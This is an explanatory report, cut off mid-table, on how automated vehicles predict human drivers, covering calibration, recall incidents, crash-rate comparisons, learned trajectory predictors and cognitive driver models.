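# Predicting human drivers for automated vehicles: what designers need before they can trust a model

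## Why does an automated vehicle need to predict human drivers?

An automated vehicle uses software to drive itself within set conditions, such as a mapped part of a city or a limited range of weather. In the United States, several companies have put such vehicles on public roads, mostly as taxis. Waymo, which began as a Google project, opened a public driverless service in Phoenix in 2020 and later added San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Cruise, a General Motors company, ran driverless cars until October 2023. Zoox had about 270 vehicles on the road in the spring of 2025.

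Most vehicles around an automated vehicle have a human driver. Engineers call this mixed traffic. In their review of the field, *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, Crosato, Tian and colleagues (2023) consider it unlikely that full automation will replace mixed traffic soon. The automated vehicle's software therefore has to estimate what nearby drivers will do in the next few seconds, as a path, a choice or a set of probabilities. This is called behaviour prediction, and it relies on a driver model. Some driver models are neural networks trained on recorded traffic, and others are equations that represent how a person perceives, decides and moves.

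### From sensors to steering

The software runs in four stages, each using the output of the one before. Perception uses raw sensor data to work out where the vehicle is and what else is on the road. Prediction estimates where those other objects will go. Planning decides what the vehicle will do, usually by choosing a maneuver, such as a lane change to the left, and then working out a detailed path for it. Control turns the path into steering, throttle and braking.

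Fang Da, an engineer at the company QCraft, writes in *Comprehensive Reactive Safety* (2022) that the chain usually repeats about ten times a second, with each plan reaching ten seconds or more ahead. The vehicle therefore drives only the first tenth of a second of each plan before a new one replaces it.

To check a ten-second plan for collisions, an automated vehicle needs some estimate of where other road users will be during those ten seconds. A planner that has no prediction step and treats other cars as fixed obstacles is still making a prediction, because it assumes that they will stand still.

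One way to assume as little as possible about other drivers is to guard against everything their cars could physically do. Engineers compute a reachable set, the region that another car could occupy at each future moment, and keep the automated vehicle's plan out of it. Da shows why this fails in ordinary traffic. Suppose an automated vehicle wants to pass a slower car in the next lane. Because the slower car could change lanes, speed up or brake, its reachable set fills both lanes within a few seconds. The automated vehicle then has to brake and stay behind the slower car, even though they are in different lanes. A human driver would see that the slower car can't block both lanes at the same time.

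Da proposes planning a strategy, which is one path for each possible future, instead of a single path that must be safe in all of them. Da proves that the vehicle will not collide if each path avoids collision in its own future and any two paths differ only after the vehicle has had time to see which future is coming. The proof assumes that the real future is among those the prediction step listed, so a strategy still depends on prediction, though to a lesser extent.

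### A left turn across the vehicle's path

In this example, an automated vehicle is going straight at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) on a road where traffic keeps to the right. It is 60 m from a junction where an oncoming human driver has stopped, waiting to turn left across its path.

Three terms describe her situation. The time gap is the number of seconds until an approaching vehicle, at its present speed, reaches the point where the paths cross. Here it is 60 m divided by 13.9 m/s, about 4.3 seconds. Gap acceptance is her decision to go or wait when a gap opens. Time to collision is the number of seconds until two vehicles would hit if neither changed speed or direction. It has no value while she is stopped outside the lane, because the vehicles would not hit, although the time gap is already shrinking. If she pulled out and stalled in the lane with the vehicle 28 m away, it would be 2 seconds.

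How the vehicle can respond depends on how far it is from the crossing point when she moves. If it takes 0.3 seconds to notice that she has moved, and slows by 3 m/s² in gentle braking or 8 m/s² in an emergency stop on a dry road, then from 50 km/h it needs about 36 m to stop gently and about 16 m to stop in an emergency. At that speed, she must move when the vehicle is at least 2.6 seconds from the crossing point for it to stop gently, and at least 1.2 seconds away for it to stop at all.

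*If the planner assumes that she always waits*, the vehicle holds its speed. Most of the time this causes no problem. If she pulls out with a 2-second gap and is slow to clear the lane, the vehicle must brake hard. If she does the same with a 1-second gap, the vehicle hits her at about 22 km/h even with full braking.

If the planner assumes that a waiting driver will always pull out, the vehicle brakes for every waiting car at every junction. The vehicle has the right of way, so the driver behind has no reason to expect it to stop. The waiting driver may take the braking as an invitation to go, or may wait to see what the vehicle does next, leaving both cars stopped.

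If the planner estimates the probability p that the driver at the junction will pull out too late for a vehicle at full speed to stop, it can weigh the risk of slowing unnecessarily against the risk of hitting her. Let c be the harm of slowing a little and C the harm of a collision. If slowing would prevent the collision, it is worth doing whenever p × C is greater than c. If a collision is counted as ten thousand times worse than a small delay, the vehicle should slow once p passes one in ten thousand. Slowing from 50 to 40 km/h delays its arrival at the junction by less than a second, and at 40 km/h it could stop short of her in the case that ended in a 22 km/h impact.

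The vehicle's decision now depends on p, the probability that the other driver pulls out. If the true figure is one in a thousand and the model gives one in a hundred thousand, the vehicle drives on when it should slow. If the numbers are reversed, it slows unnecessarily at many junctions. Calibration is the match between predicted probabilities and how often the events happen. In this example, it matters more than predicting the driver's most likely action, which is nearly always to wait.

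Prediction is also harder because the turning driver's choice depends partly on what the vehicle does. From 60 m away, the vehicle leaves her a gap of 4.3 seconds at 50 km/h and a more tempting 5.4 seconds at 40 km/h. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality* (2025) treats this conflict as a game in which the turning driver can turn or wait and the oncoming driver can keep going or slow down. Neither can choose well without predicting the other's choice.

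### What wrong predictions have done on the road

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, describes a crash that followed a wrong prediction. In June 2022 a driverless Cruise car was turning left when another car came towards it at about 40 mph (64 km/h) in a right-turn lane with a 25 mph limit. The Cruise software predicted that the other car would turn right, into the Cruise car's path, and braked hard in the middle of the turn. The other car went straight on and struck the Cruise car's rear right side. The police put most of the fault on the other driver. Cruise counted one such event in more than 123,560 driverless left turns, and it stopped making these turns until it had updated its software.

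A Zoox failure comes closer to the "always goes" assumption. A car crept out of a driveway towards a Zoox vehicle's lane and then stopped. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) attributes the failure to an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would keep coming. The Zoox vehicle planned its path around that prediction and could not respond in time when the car stopped. The resulting collision, in Las Vegas on April 8, 2025, injured nobody. Zoox found that the fault arose only above 40 mph, when there is less time to correct the error.

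Needless braking also causes crashes. In April 2024, motorcycles ran into the back of two Zoox test vehicles within five days. According to Zoox, one vehicle had braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist alongside it, and the other had wrongly predicted a collision with the motorcycle that hit it, which was weaving between lanes. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) attributes four collisions, three of them with injuries, partly to hard braking by Zoox vehicles. Zoox argued that the problem was too rare and too mild to be a defect, but it recalled the software.

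These are only a few events, and companies wrote most of the descriptions themselves, so we can't use them to estimate how often prediction fails. They do show that a failure can make a vehicle too cautious or too confident, and that people get hurt in both cases.

### Who relies on a driver model, and for what

"Designers" are the people who choose a driver model and are responsible for the result. They include the engineers who write prediction and planning software, the teams that test it, and the safety assessors, at companies and regulators, who judge whether a vehicle is fit for the road. *Models of human behavior for human-robot interaction and automated driving* (Markkula and Dogar, 2022), a survey of how roboticists use models of people, lists several purposes for these models. Four matter most for vehicles, and relying on a model means something different in each.

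A prediction model on board the vehicle estimates what the drivers around it will do. Relying on the model means letting the vehicle brake or hold its speed based on these estimates, ten times a second, with nobody checking them. The model has to be right about the particular driver at that moment, and when the driver's next move is uncertain, it has to give probabilities that match how often each outcome happens. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), a review, lists calibrated uncertainty among the things a planner needs besides accuracy.

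In the simplest design, the software predicts what other drivers will do, then plans around that prediction. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) notes that this can make a vehicle overly cautious, because the plan doesn't account for how others would make room for it. An interaction-aware controller plans by predicting how people will respond to its own actions. In *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026), a simulated vehicle had to turn left across dense oncoming traffic where only some cars would yield, and it edged forward to find out which ones. Over 20 runs it had no collisions and got stuck once, while one rival planner ended in deadlock and another waited when it could have gone. Twenty runs are too few to rule out a true collision rate above one in ten.

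An automated vehicle that uses a model to choose its actions needs the model to be right about what a driver *would* do if the vehicle acted differently. Recordings of traffic show only what drivers did in the situations that arose. If the model overestimates a driver's willingness to yield, the vehicle moves into a space that the driver is about to fill.

**Simulated traffic for testing.** The model drives the other cars in a computer simulation while test engineers watch how the automated vehicle copes. It needs to reproduce the range of human driving, including bad driving, with each behavior about as frequent as it is in real traffic, but it doesn't need to predict what a particular person will do next. Markkula and Dogar give the example of a car in front that never reacts late and never brakes too hard. An automated vehicle prepared only for lead cars like this won't be defensive enough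 around real ones, yet it would pass a test in a simulation full of them.

A model of a human driver can serve as a standard for judging an automated vehicle. An assessor may use a model of a careful driver to judge whether such a person would have avoided a given crash. United Nations Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, already contains a model of an attentive human driver for comparison. A model used this way represents how people ought to drive rather than how they do drive. This report later considers whether any model can fill that role.

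A model can be good enough for one of these uses and useless for another. A simple rule for following the car ahead may produce plausible traffic in a simulated motorway but be no help in predicting what a driver waiting to turn left will do. Designers therefore can't judge whether to trust a model until they know what it will be used for.

### The objection from crash rates

Automated vehicles in the best-documented fleet, Waymo's, already crash less than people do, so a newcomer might ask why predicting human drivers is still a problem. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares Waymo's vehicles with human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body that insurers fund, published it in July 2026.

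The two sets of crashes were hard to compare because companies had to report almost any contact to NHTSA, while people fail to report about half of their crashes to the police. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 federal records for July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates and ineligible incidents, leaving 736. They read the written account of each one and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159 (22%). Of these, 64 involved Waymo vehicles with no human driver. The crash rates use only those 64 because no other company publishes its mileage. For comparison, they used human drivers' police-reported crashes in the same urban areas, excluding freeways, where driverless Waymo vehicles did not yet run.

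| Crashes per million miles | Waymo, driverless | Human drivers | Waymo rate as a share of human rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Running into the vehicle ahead | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Being struck from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Side-on and angled | 0.46 | 1.18 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |

Waymo's overall rate was 68% below the human one. The rear-end figures are the most relevant to prediction. Waymo vehicles ran into the car in front only twice in 50 million miles. Other drivers ran into Waymo vehicles at a rate 40% below the human one, but the interval for the ratio of the two rates reaches just past 1, so the data do not quite rule out no difference. Side-on or angled crashes, the type in the left-turn example, were Waymo's most common, at 23 of the 64. Waymo's advantage is greatest in avoiding the car ahead, because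 the vehicle has most control over that distance, and smaller where the outcome also depends on what somebody else does.

Teoh and colleagues note several limits to their comparison. Judging a crash from a short and partly redacted account is subjective. About half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, against 8% of the human drivers' crashes, and there is no mileage data by speed limit to correct for this. The human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a vehicle that does better than it is not necessarily "safe". About half of the Waymo vehicles that crashed were empty, which lowers the injury count. Results also varied by city, with Waymo's rate 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, where it was based on just two crashes.

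The study covers too few miles to show much about deaths either. Human drivers had a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles in these places. Waymo had none in 50 million, but a fleet with the human average rate would also have had none about one time in three. Waymo (2026) has since reported 82% fewer injury crashes over 220 million miles up to March 2026, and Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, relayed a later company count of 841 fewer over 271 million miles.

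The record is good, but it comes from vehicles that constantly predict other drivers, and it gives no reason to think they could do without prediction. A low average is also weak evidence about rare situations. Cruise's software handled more than 100,000 left turns before it encountered a speeding driver in the wrong lane, and a large fleet regularly encounters situations that rare.

Crash rates also leave out most of what happens in traffic. A vehicle that waits at a junction until the road is empty will have a low crash rate, but it will delay the traffic behind it. Deadlocks and needless stops appear in the statistics only when another driver runs into the back of the vehicle, and even then the report may list the other vehicle as the striking one.

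Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to other companies or to cities Waymo has not yet entered. Their data also exclude freeways, where Waymo has since had problems. In *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*, Sinkewicz (2026) reported two recalls that November, one over closed freeway lanes and one over manual traffic control. Neither was over a failure to predict a driver, but merging onto a freeway requires predicting people who behave differently there, in traffic moving at twice the speed of the left-turn example. A model that has worked well on city streets has not yet been tested on those predictions.

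## How do data-driven models predict drivers?

A data-driven model learns its predictions from recorded traffic and contains little theory of how people decide. Engineers compare such models with a baseline that involves no learning.

### The constant-velocity baseline

A constant-velocity model assumes that every road user will keep its current speed and direction. On a clear motorway this can be nearly right for several seconds, but it fails as soon as somebody brakes or turns. A car that brakes gently, at 3 m/s², from 50 km/h stops after 32 m, but the model predicts that it will be 111 m down the road after eight seconds.

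A driver waiting to turn left has a velocity of zero, so the model predicts that she will stay there indefinitely. A planner that relies on this prediction therefore assumes she will always wait.

Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, measured how much learning improves on this. They introduced the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, 574 hours of driving from six US cities, which they built by searching a far larger archive for merges, unprotected turns and other moments when road users affect one another. A model receives one second of a scene and predicts the next eight. Its score is the displacement error, the average distance between predicted and actual positions over those eight seconds. The learned models used an LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time.

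| Model and the information it receives | Guesses per vehicle | Average error for vehicles (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1 | 11.0 |
| LSTM, past motion only | 6 | 2.63 |
| LSTM, plus interactions between road users | 6 | 1.67 |
| LSTM, plus map | 6 | 1.54 |
| LSTM, plus map and interactions | 6 | 1.36 |
| LSTM, plus map, interactions and traffic signals | 6 | 1.34 |

The drop from 11.0 m to 2.63 m overstates the benefit of learning, because the score counts only the closest of the LSTM's six guesses. Ettinger and colleagues also preferentially selected vehicles that don't drive straight at a steady speed, which are harder for the baseline to predict. The comparison among the LSTM versions is fair, since each gets six guesses. Adding either the map or the interactions cuts the error by about 40%, and adding both cuts it in half. Adding traffic signals as well makes almost no difference.

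### What a modern predictor receives

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a research model at Waymo that uses five seconds of history to predict the next 11 seconds. The model receives a track of each road user's position, heading, speed and size at each moment. It also receives a map made of short line segments labelled by type, along with each traffic light's position, its state and the perception software's confidence in that state.

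In the left-turn example, the model would receive a stationary car, a lane that curves across the oncoming one, a green light and a vehicle 60 m away travelling at 13.9 m/s. It would have no information about where the driver is looking, whether her front wheels have turned or whether her indicator is on. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that this limited description of the scene is one reason their models' errors level off.

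### From the scene to several futures

The predictor in *Mode-as-Sequence* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) did well in Waymo's public competitions. Like most current designs, it has an encoder that turns the scene into numbers and a decoder that turns those numbers into possible futures.

The encoder represents each road user and each piece of map as a vector, a list of numbers. It then updates each vector with an operation called attention, which assigns the other vectors weights that add up to one and mixes in their content in those proportions. In the encoder that Zhou and colleagues use, each road user's vector is updated first from its own past, then from the map around it and then from the other road users, and this sequence runs twice. By the end, the waiting car's vector contains information about the vehicle approaching it. Nobody programs a rule about time gaps. If drivers in the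 recordings turn more often when the gap is 5.4 seconds than when it is 4.3, training adjusts the model to reflect that.

The decoder produces a small set of possible futures, usually six, each a path with a confidence between 0 and 1. For the waiting driver, it might give 0.9 to staying put until the vehicle has passed and then turning, 0.3 to staying put throughout, and 0.05 to turning immediately. These invented figures add up to more than 1, which the design of Zhou and colleagues allows. They argue that a planner needs only the ranking.

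The planner in the left-turn example also needs an estimate of p, the probability that she pulls out too late, that is precise enough to distinguish one in a thousand from one in a hundred thousand. The immediate turn could rank last in either case.

A planner can allow for the chance that even proper probabilities are wrong. In *Uncertainty-Aware Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving in Mixed Traffic Environment*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a predictor that divides its probability among five maneuvers: keep speed, accelerate, slow, and change lane left or right. They measure how evenly the probability is spread, giving nearby cars more weight. The more even the spread, the further their planner searches from the predicted probabilities for less favorable ones, and it values each option by the worst it finds. They report safer and smoother driving in simulation. But the method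 measures only the uncertainty in the predictor's own output, so it would treat an "inaccurately confident" prediction, like the one Zoox reported, as safe.

### Learning from one recorded future

Training is difficult because each recorded scene has only one outcome. Suppose that 70 out of 100 drivers in similar scenes waited and 30 turned. A model trained to predict a single path by minimizing squared distance from the recorded paths does best by predicting their average. That average puts the driver about a third of the way through the turn, stopped in the oncoming lane, where none of the 100 drivers stopped.

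The usual remedy is winner-takes-all training. The model proposes six paths, and training moves only the closest one towards the recorded path. One path can then specialize in waiting and another in turning. But some of the six end up as near-copies of each other, with no clear basis for ranking them.

Zhou and colleagues have the decoder produce the paths in order, so that each can take account of those before it. Let d(k) be the distance between path k and the recorded one, and δ a tolerance. Training selects the first path in the order with d(k) ≤ δ, or the closest path if none qualifies. The quantity to minimize is

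loss = path error + λ₁ × confidence error + λ₂ × ranking error

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the relative importance of each term. The path error pulls the selected path towards the recorded one. The confidence error pushes the selected path's confidence towards 1 and the others towards 0. The ranking error is a penalty that applies unless the selected path's confidence beats that of each non-matching path by at least 0.1.

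These choices affect calibration. If a future happens once in a thousand scenes, an ordinary logarithmic penalty is lowest on average when the model gives that future a confidence of 0.1%. Zhou and colleagues use a focal loss, which gives less weight to cases that the model already gets right. In the most common form of that loss, the best confidence for the same future is about 7%. A vehicle that used this figure as a probability would brake for nearly every waiting car, so designers need to correct the confidences against recorded frequencies before using them.

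On Waymo's benchmark, this training slightly improved the ranking of paths but made the paths slightly less accurate. Mean average precision, which rewards high confidence in paths that turn out right, was 0.451, compared with 0.445 for an established model with the same encoder. The average error of the best of six paths was 0.52 m, compared with 0.51 m for the established model.

### Predicting several drivers together

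Separate predictions for each driver can contradict each other. Suppose the vehicle approaching the junction also has a human driver, and a model gives a 30% probability that the waiting driver turns now and a 70% probability that the oncoming driver keeps going. Multiplying these gives a 21% chance that both happen, although in practice one nearly always gives way to the other. The number of combinations also grows quickly, reaching about 1.7 million for eight road users with six possible futures each.

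A joint model predicts the movements of road users together, so it can match one driver's turn with another's slowing in the same predicted future. Ettinger and colleagues trained a basic LSTM on pairs of interacting road users, once to predict them jointly and once separately. Both versions had an error of 0.65 m at three seconds. At eight seconds, the error was 3.81 m for the joint version and 4.16 m for the separate one. Joint prediction helped only once the two road users had had time to affect each other.

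*MotionLM*, a 2023 model, treats joint prediction like text generation, and Waymo's later research model follows it. *MotionLM* (2023) replaces words with motion tokens, each a small displacement from a fixed vocabulary. Baniodeh and colleagues write the probability of a whole future for M road users, given the scene S, as

p(future | S) = ∏ₜ ∏ₘ p(aₜᵐ | all road users' earlier tokens, S)

where aₜᵐ is the token of road user m at step t. Training raises the probability of the tokens that match the recording. Their model covers eight road users over 11 seconds in 176 tokens, which works out at one step every half second. Within a step, the road users choose independently, so in this model one driver can react to another only at the next step.

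Engineers get a probability from such a model by generating many futures and counting how often an event occurs. If the waiting driver pulls out in 3 of 64 futures, the estimated probability is about 5%. Baniodeh and colleagues generated 64 futures for their main accuracy tests and at most 1,024 elsewhere. These samples are large enough to find the likely outcomes but too small to estimate a risk of one in ten thousand. An event that rare would appear in only about one in ten samples of 1,024.

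### Simulated traffic that learns from recordings

A joint model can also generate traffic for testing. It predicts every vehicle's next small movement, the simulator moves the vehicles, and the model predicts again from the new positions. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) survey these methods in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* and describe their main difficulty, covariate shift. A small error puts a simulated car in a position no recorded driver was in, where the model has less training data to draw on and makes a larger error.

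Waymo runs a yearly competition for models that simulate traffic. Each model continues every recorded scene 32 times, and the scoring software checks how probable the real outcome was among those continuations. It compares speeds and accelerations, distances and collisions between road users, and behavior relative to the map, such as leaving the road. The result is a realism score from 0 to 1.

| Simulated traffic | Realism score |
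|---|---|
| SUMO, a widely used simulator with hand-written rules | 0.653 |
| Cars that learned only by driving among copies of themselves | 0.68 |
| A steerable model that imitates recorded drivers | 0.715 |
| Cars that learned among copies, plus a little human data | 0.725 |
| SMART, which imitates 52 days of human driving | 0.755 |

The SUMO score comes from *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025), and the steerable model's score comes from *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026). The other scores come from *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026). Waymo revises the scoring every year, so small differences between scores from different papers mean little.

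SMART produced the most realistic traffic in the table, but it collided more often and completed fewer trips than the cars that learned among copies of themselves with a little human data. The steerable model lost most of its points for collisions and leaving the road, which its developers attribute to errors that build up over eight seconds. Such collisions are a problem for test engineers because real drivers would not have had them. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) adds separate counts of collisions, off-road driving and traffic violations for every moving vehicle, since the competition scores only some of them.

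Developers have also begun to train models directly on the realism score. *RLFTSim* (2026) takes a model that already imitates traffic and rewards it for raising that score. The score is no longer an independent check on that model, so designers need another test.

### Inferred rewards, and systems with no separate prediction

Other methods infer what drivers want instead of copying what they do. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward, a formula that scores outcomes such as delay and risk, that would make the recorded driving close to the best choice. A model can then predict what a driver with those preferences would do in a new situation. But many different rewards fit the same recordings. The waiting driver may turn into a short gap because she is in a hurry or because she misjudges the gap, and a recording of the turn doesn't show which. A common solution is to pick the reward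 that makes the recordings most probable while assuming as little else as possible.

A related method trains a second network to tell simulated driving from real driving, and rewards the driving model when the second network classifies its output as real. Rahmani and colleagues cite a highway study in which this produced more realistic driving than direct imitation, especially over longer periods. They also report that the training is unstable, particularly with several vehicles.

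An end-to-end system uses one network that takes in camera and lidar (laser scanner) data, often with a map and the vehicle's own speed, and outputs a planned path or even steering commands. Engineers train the whole network together, so each part adapts to the goal of driving well, and no information is lost in a hand-designed summary such as a list of tracks.

The drawback is that an end-to-end system may give designers no explicit prediction to examine, because its prediction about the other driver may exist only as a pattern across the network's internal numbers. After the Cruise and Zoox collisions, by contrast, each company could trace the failure to a particular wrong prediction. Some end-to-end designs keep the intermediate steps. UniAD, for example, tracks road users and forecasts their motion before planning, so engineers can examine those outputs. Others attach a language model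 that explains each action in words, but Rahmani and colleagues warn that such models can produce plausible but false reasons.

### The case for learning from data

The best argument for data-driven models is the range of situations they cover. Baniodeh and colleagues used 447,000 hours of driving, nearly 800 times as much as the 2021 dataset. Their data include freeways, construction zones, emergency vehicles and negotiations with pedestrians at crossings. Engineers would have to write separate rules for each of these, whereas one network can learn from all of them. Learned traffic also scores higher than SUMO's rule-based traffic on Waymo's measure of realism.

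Predictions have also improved steadily. On Waymo's benchmark, the 2021 LSTM had a mean average precision of about 0.22, averaged over vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, while Zhou and colleagues' model reaches 0.45. The two figures average over different time horizons, so the true improvement is somewhat smaller.

Baniodeh and colleagues studied whether more data and computing power reliably bring further gains. They trained 84 models with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The training loss L fell with the computing power C according to

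L(C) = a × Cᵇ + L∞

where b is negative and L∞ is a floor that no amount of computing removes. With ten times the computing power, the best use of it is a model about four times as large and nearly three times as much data. At equal computing power, the best driving model is about 50 times smaller than the best language model, which makes it easier to run on board a vehicle.

Models with lower loss also drove better. The team adapted the models to drive a simulated vehicle in 30-second runs. They counted a run as a failure if the vehicle collided or travelled much more or less far than the human driver had. Failures fell as computing power rose. Earlier studies had often found that good scores against recordings did not carry over to driving. Those studies compared models of different designs, while this one varied only the scale.

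This evidence is limited because Waymo tested its own models on its own data, and because learned models controlled some of the traffic around the simulated vehicle and may make the same mistakes as the models being tested. The rest of the traffic was replayed from recordings. The floor could exist because drivers are truly unpredictable, or only because the data and inputs were limited. In an earlier study that used less computing power, the largest models overfitted, meaning they memorized their training scenes instead of learning patterns that carry over to new ones.

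### Few crashes to learn from

Crashes are rare even in very large datasets. The 447,000 hours cover 5.6 million miles. At the human rate in the Insurance Institute's comparison, 4.06 crashes per million miles, that distance would include about 23 police-reportable crashes. The recording cars had trained safety drivers and probably crashed less, although their sensors may have caught other people's crashes. Crashes were also rare in a large US study of ordinary drivers, which recorded hundreds of crashes and thousands of near-crashes, according to *Simulating the Unseen* (2025).

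A shortage of similar scenes matters most for the small probabilities that determine whether the vehicle should slow down. To estimate the probability of a one-in-ten-thousand event to within about a third, a model needs around ten examples of it, and so about 100,000 similar scenes. No one has collected that many for an unusual junction.

Models can also predict too many crashes. *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* (2026) tested three predictors on drivers steering around a crash site and counted the predicted collisions that never happened. One predictor had a high rate of false crashes at every time horizon because its predicted paths were so widely scattered. A vehicle that relied on it would brake unnecessarily.

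Data on real emergencies is scarce, so developers train on near-crashes, give rare scenes more weight and create emergencies in simulation. *Risk-Informed Diffusion Transformer for Long-Tail Trajectory Prediction in the Crash Scenario* (2025) added a measure of risk to the model's input and improved its predictions of rare paths, but the crash data came only from rear-end crashes on a highway. *Knowledge-Data-Dual-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Control in Mixed Traffic* (2026) combines predicted paths with fixed physical safety limits. When a simulated car ahead braked suddenly, the automated vehicle collided in 1.0% of runs, much less often than with two rival controllers. That result depends on how realistically the simulated driver brakes, which is hard to check with so little data from real emergencies.

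### Unfamiliar places

A model can learn the habits of a location instead of the habits of drivers. Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019), in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, found that the constant-velocity model predicted pedestrians better than the best neural networks of the time. The networks had learned where people tended to walk in the training scenes, which made their predictions worse elsewhere. The study is old and concerns pedestrians, so it doesn't show that today's vehicle predictors would lose to constant velocity, but it does show how a network can do well in familiar places for reasons that don't apply in new ones.

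*Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* reports that most methods lose much of their accuracy on data unlike their training data, and lists road layouts, traffic density and driving norms among the things that change. A model trained on data from a city where turning drivers wait for long gaps will underestimate the probability that a driver turns into a short gap in a city where drivers don't wait.

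One way to help a model predict drivers in unfamiliar places is to describe positions relative to each road user instead of on a fixed map, so that a junction produces the same input whichever way it faces. Another is to train on several datasets at once. On the road, software can check whether a scene resembles the training data and make the vehicle more cautious if it doesn't. Engineers can add the unfamiliar scenes to the next round of training, though this protects later vehicles more than the first one to arrive in a new city.

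### Correlations mistaken for causes

Some models score well by exploiting patterns that don't require understanding traffic. Rahmani and colleagues describe two studies of end-to-end planners on nuScenes, a public driving dataset. A simple network that received only the vehicle's own state, and nothing about other road users, came about as close to the human driver's recorded path as sophisticated planners with cameras. Most of the recordings show straight driving, where keeping the present speed is nearly always right. Models that generate motion tokens can learn a similar shortcut, repeating the previous token. One team addressed this by making the model predict several steps as a single unit, so that it couldn't just copy the previous token.

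The confusion is more dangerous for an interaction-aware controller. Suppose waiting drivers in the recordings usually turned when the oncoming car slowed, but many of those cars were slowing to turn off the road themselves, with an indicator on. The model's input doesn't include indicators, so it learns that slowing makes people turn. If the automated vehicle then slowed slightly as a precaution, its controller would predict that the waiting driver will turn, when she may well stay put.

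Ettinger and colleagues measured how much one road user's actual path helps predict another's. Giving the model the first path changed its prediction of the second far more in interactive scenes than in ordinary ones. This shows that the paths are related, but not what the second driver would have done if the first had acted differently.

Developers can disturb the recorded paths during training, so that the model practices recovering from positions the human driver never reached. They can also let the model drive in simulation and have an expert correct its choices, or fine-tune it with penalties for collisions. A Waymo planner trained on over 100,000 miles of real driving, with both imitation and such penalties, handled difficult scenes better than one trained by imitation alone. These methods improve how the automated vehicle drives, but engineers can't use them to learn how a real driver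 would respond to a move that no vehicle in the recordings made. To find out, they would have to make that move in front of real drivers, on a test track or in a driving simulator.

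## How do cognitive models predict drivers?

A cognitive model predicts a driver's behavior from assumptions about how people perceive, decide and move. Researchers usually develop these models with experiments in driving simulators. Some models represent a single choice between going and waiting, while others represent two people who keep responding to each other for several seconds.

### What a driver can see

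A driver waiting to turn left sees the image of an oncoming vehicle grow, but she doesn't know the vehicle's speed. A vehicle 1.8 m wide and 60 m away fills an angle of about 1.8/60 = 0.03 radians, or 1.7 degrees. If it approaches at 13.9 m/s, that angle grows by about 0.4 degrees per second. Psychologists call this growth looming. It is slow when the vehicle is far away and speeds up steeply as the vehicle gets closer. At 30 m and the same speed, the image is twice as wide as at 60 m but grows four times as fast.

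A person can estimate the time gap to an approaching vehicle by dividing the angle it takes up in their view by the rate at which that angle grows. If the angle is 1.7 degrees and grows by 0.4 degrees per second, the time gap is about 4.3 seconds. This equals distance divided by speed, but the person doesn't need to know the vehicle's size, distance or speed. *Models of Human Decision-Making* (Markkula, Romano and colleagues, 2018) uses this ratio, τ, to model how people respond to approaching vehicles. Changes in τ also show whether the vehicle is braking hard enough to stop. At a steady speed, τ falls by one second every second. If the vehicle brakes at a constant rate a to stop exactly at the crossing point, its distance is v²/2a, so τ equals v/2a and falls by only half a second every second.

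Small errors in judging the angle matter more at greater distances. An error of a tenth of a degree misplaces the vehicle by about 3.5 m at 60 m and about 14 m at 120 m.

The driver also has to be looking, and some models predict where drivers look. But Rahmani and colleagues point out that gaze and attention differ, since people can shift attention without moving their eyes. *Now or never* (Zgonnikov, van Niekerk and colleagues, 2026) combines eye tracking with response times to study how drivers decide to merge onto a highway.

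### From noisy evidence to a decision

A driver can't reliably judge an object's approach from one glance at its slowly growing image. Evidence accumulation models assume that the driver adds up noisy impressions over time and acts once the total reaches a threshold. *Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviews 28 studies of these models in traffic, nearly all of which use a version of the drift-diffusion model. A version with two thresholds predicts which option a person chooses and when, while a version with one threshold predicts only when a person acts, for example when a driver brakes.

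Zgonnikov, Abbink and Markkula (2022), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, adapted the model to left turns across oncoming traffic. In each short interval dt, the evidence x changes by

dx = α × (T + β × d − θ) × dt + dW

The driver goes if x reaches the upper threshold first and waits if it reaches the lower one first. The fitted values below come from a later simulator experiment, reported by Zgonnikov, Beckers and colleagues (2024) in *Nudging human drivers via implicit communication by automated vehicles*. Nineteen people turned left in front of an automated vehicle that came into view 80 m away, with a time gap of 4.5 or 5.5 seconds.

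| Term | Meaning | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|
| T | Time gap in seconds | Falls as the vehicle approaches |
| d | Distance to the vehicle in meters | Falls as the vehicle approaches |
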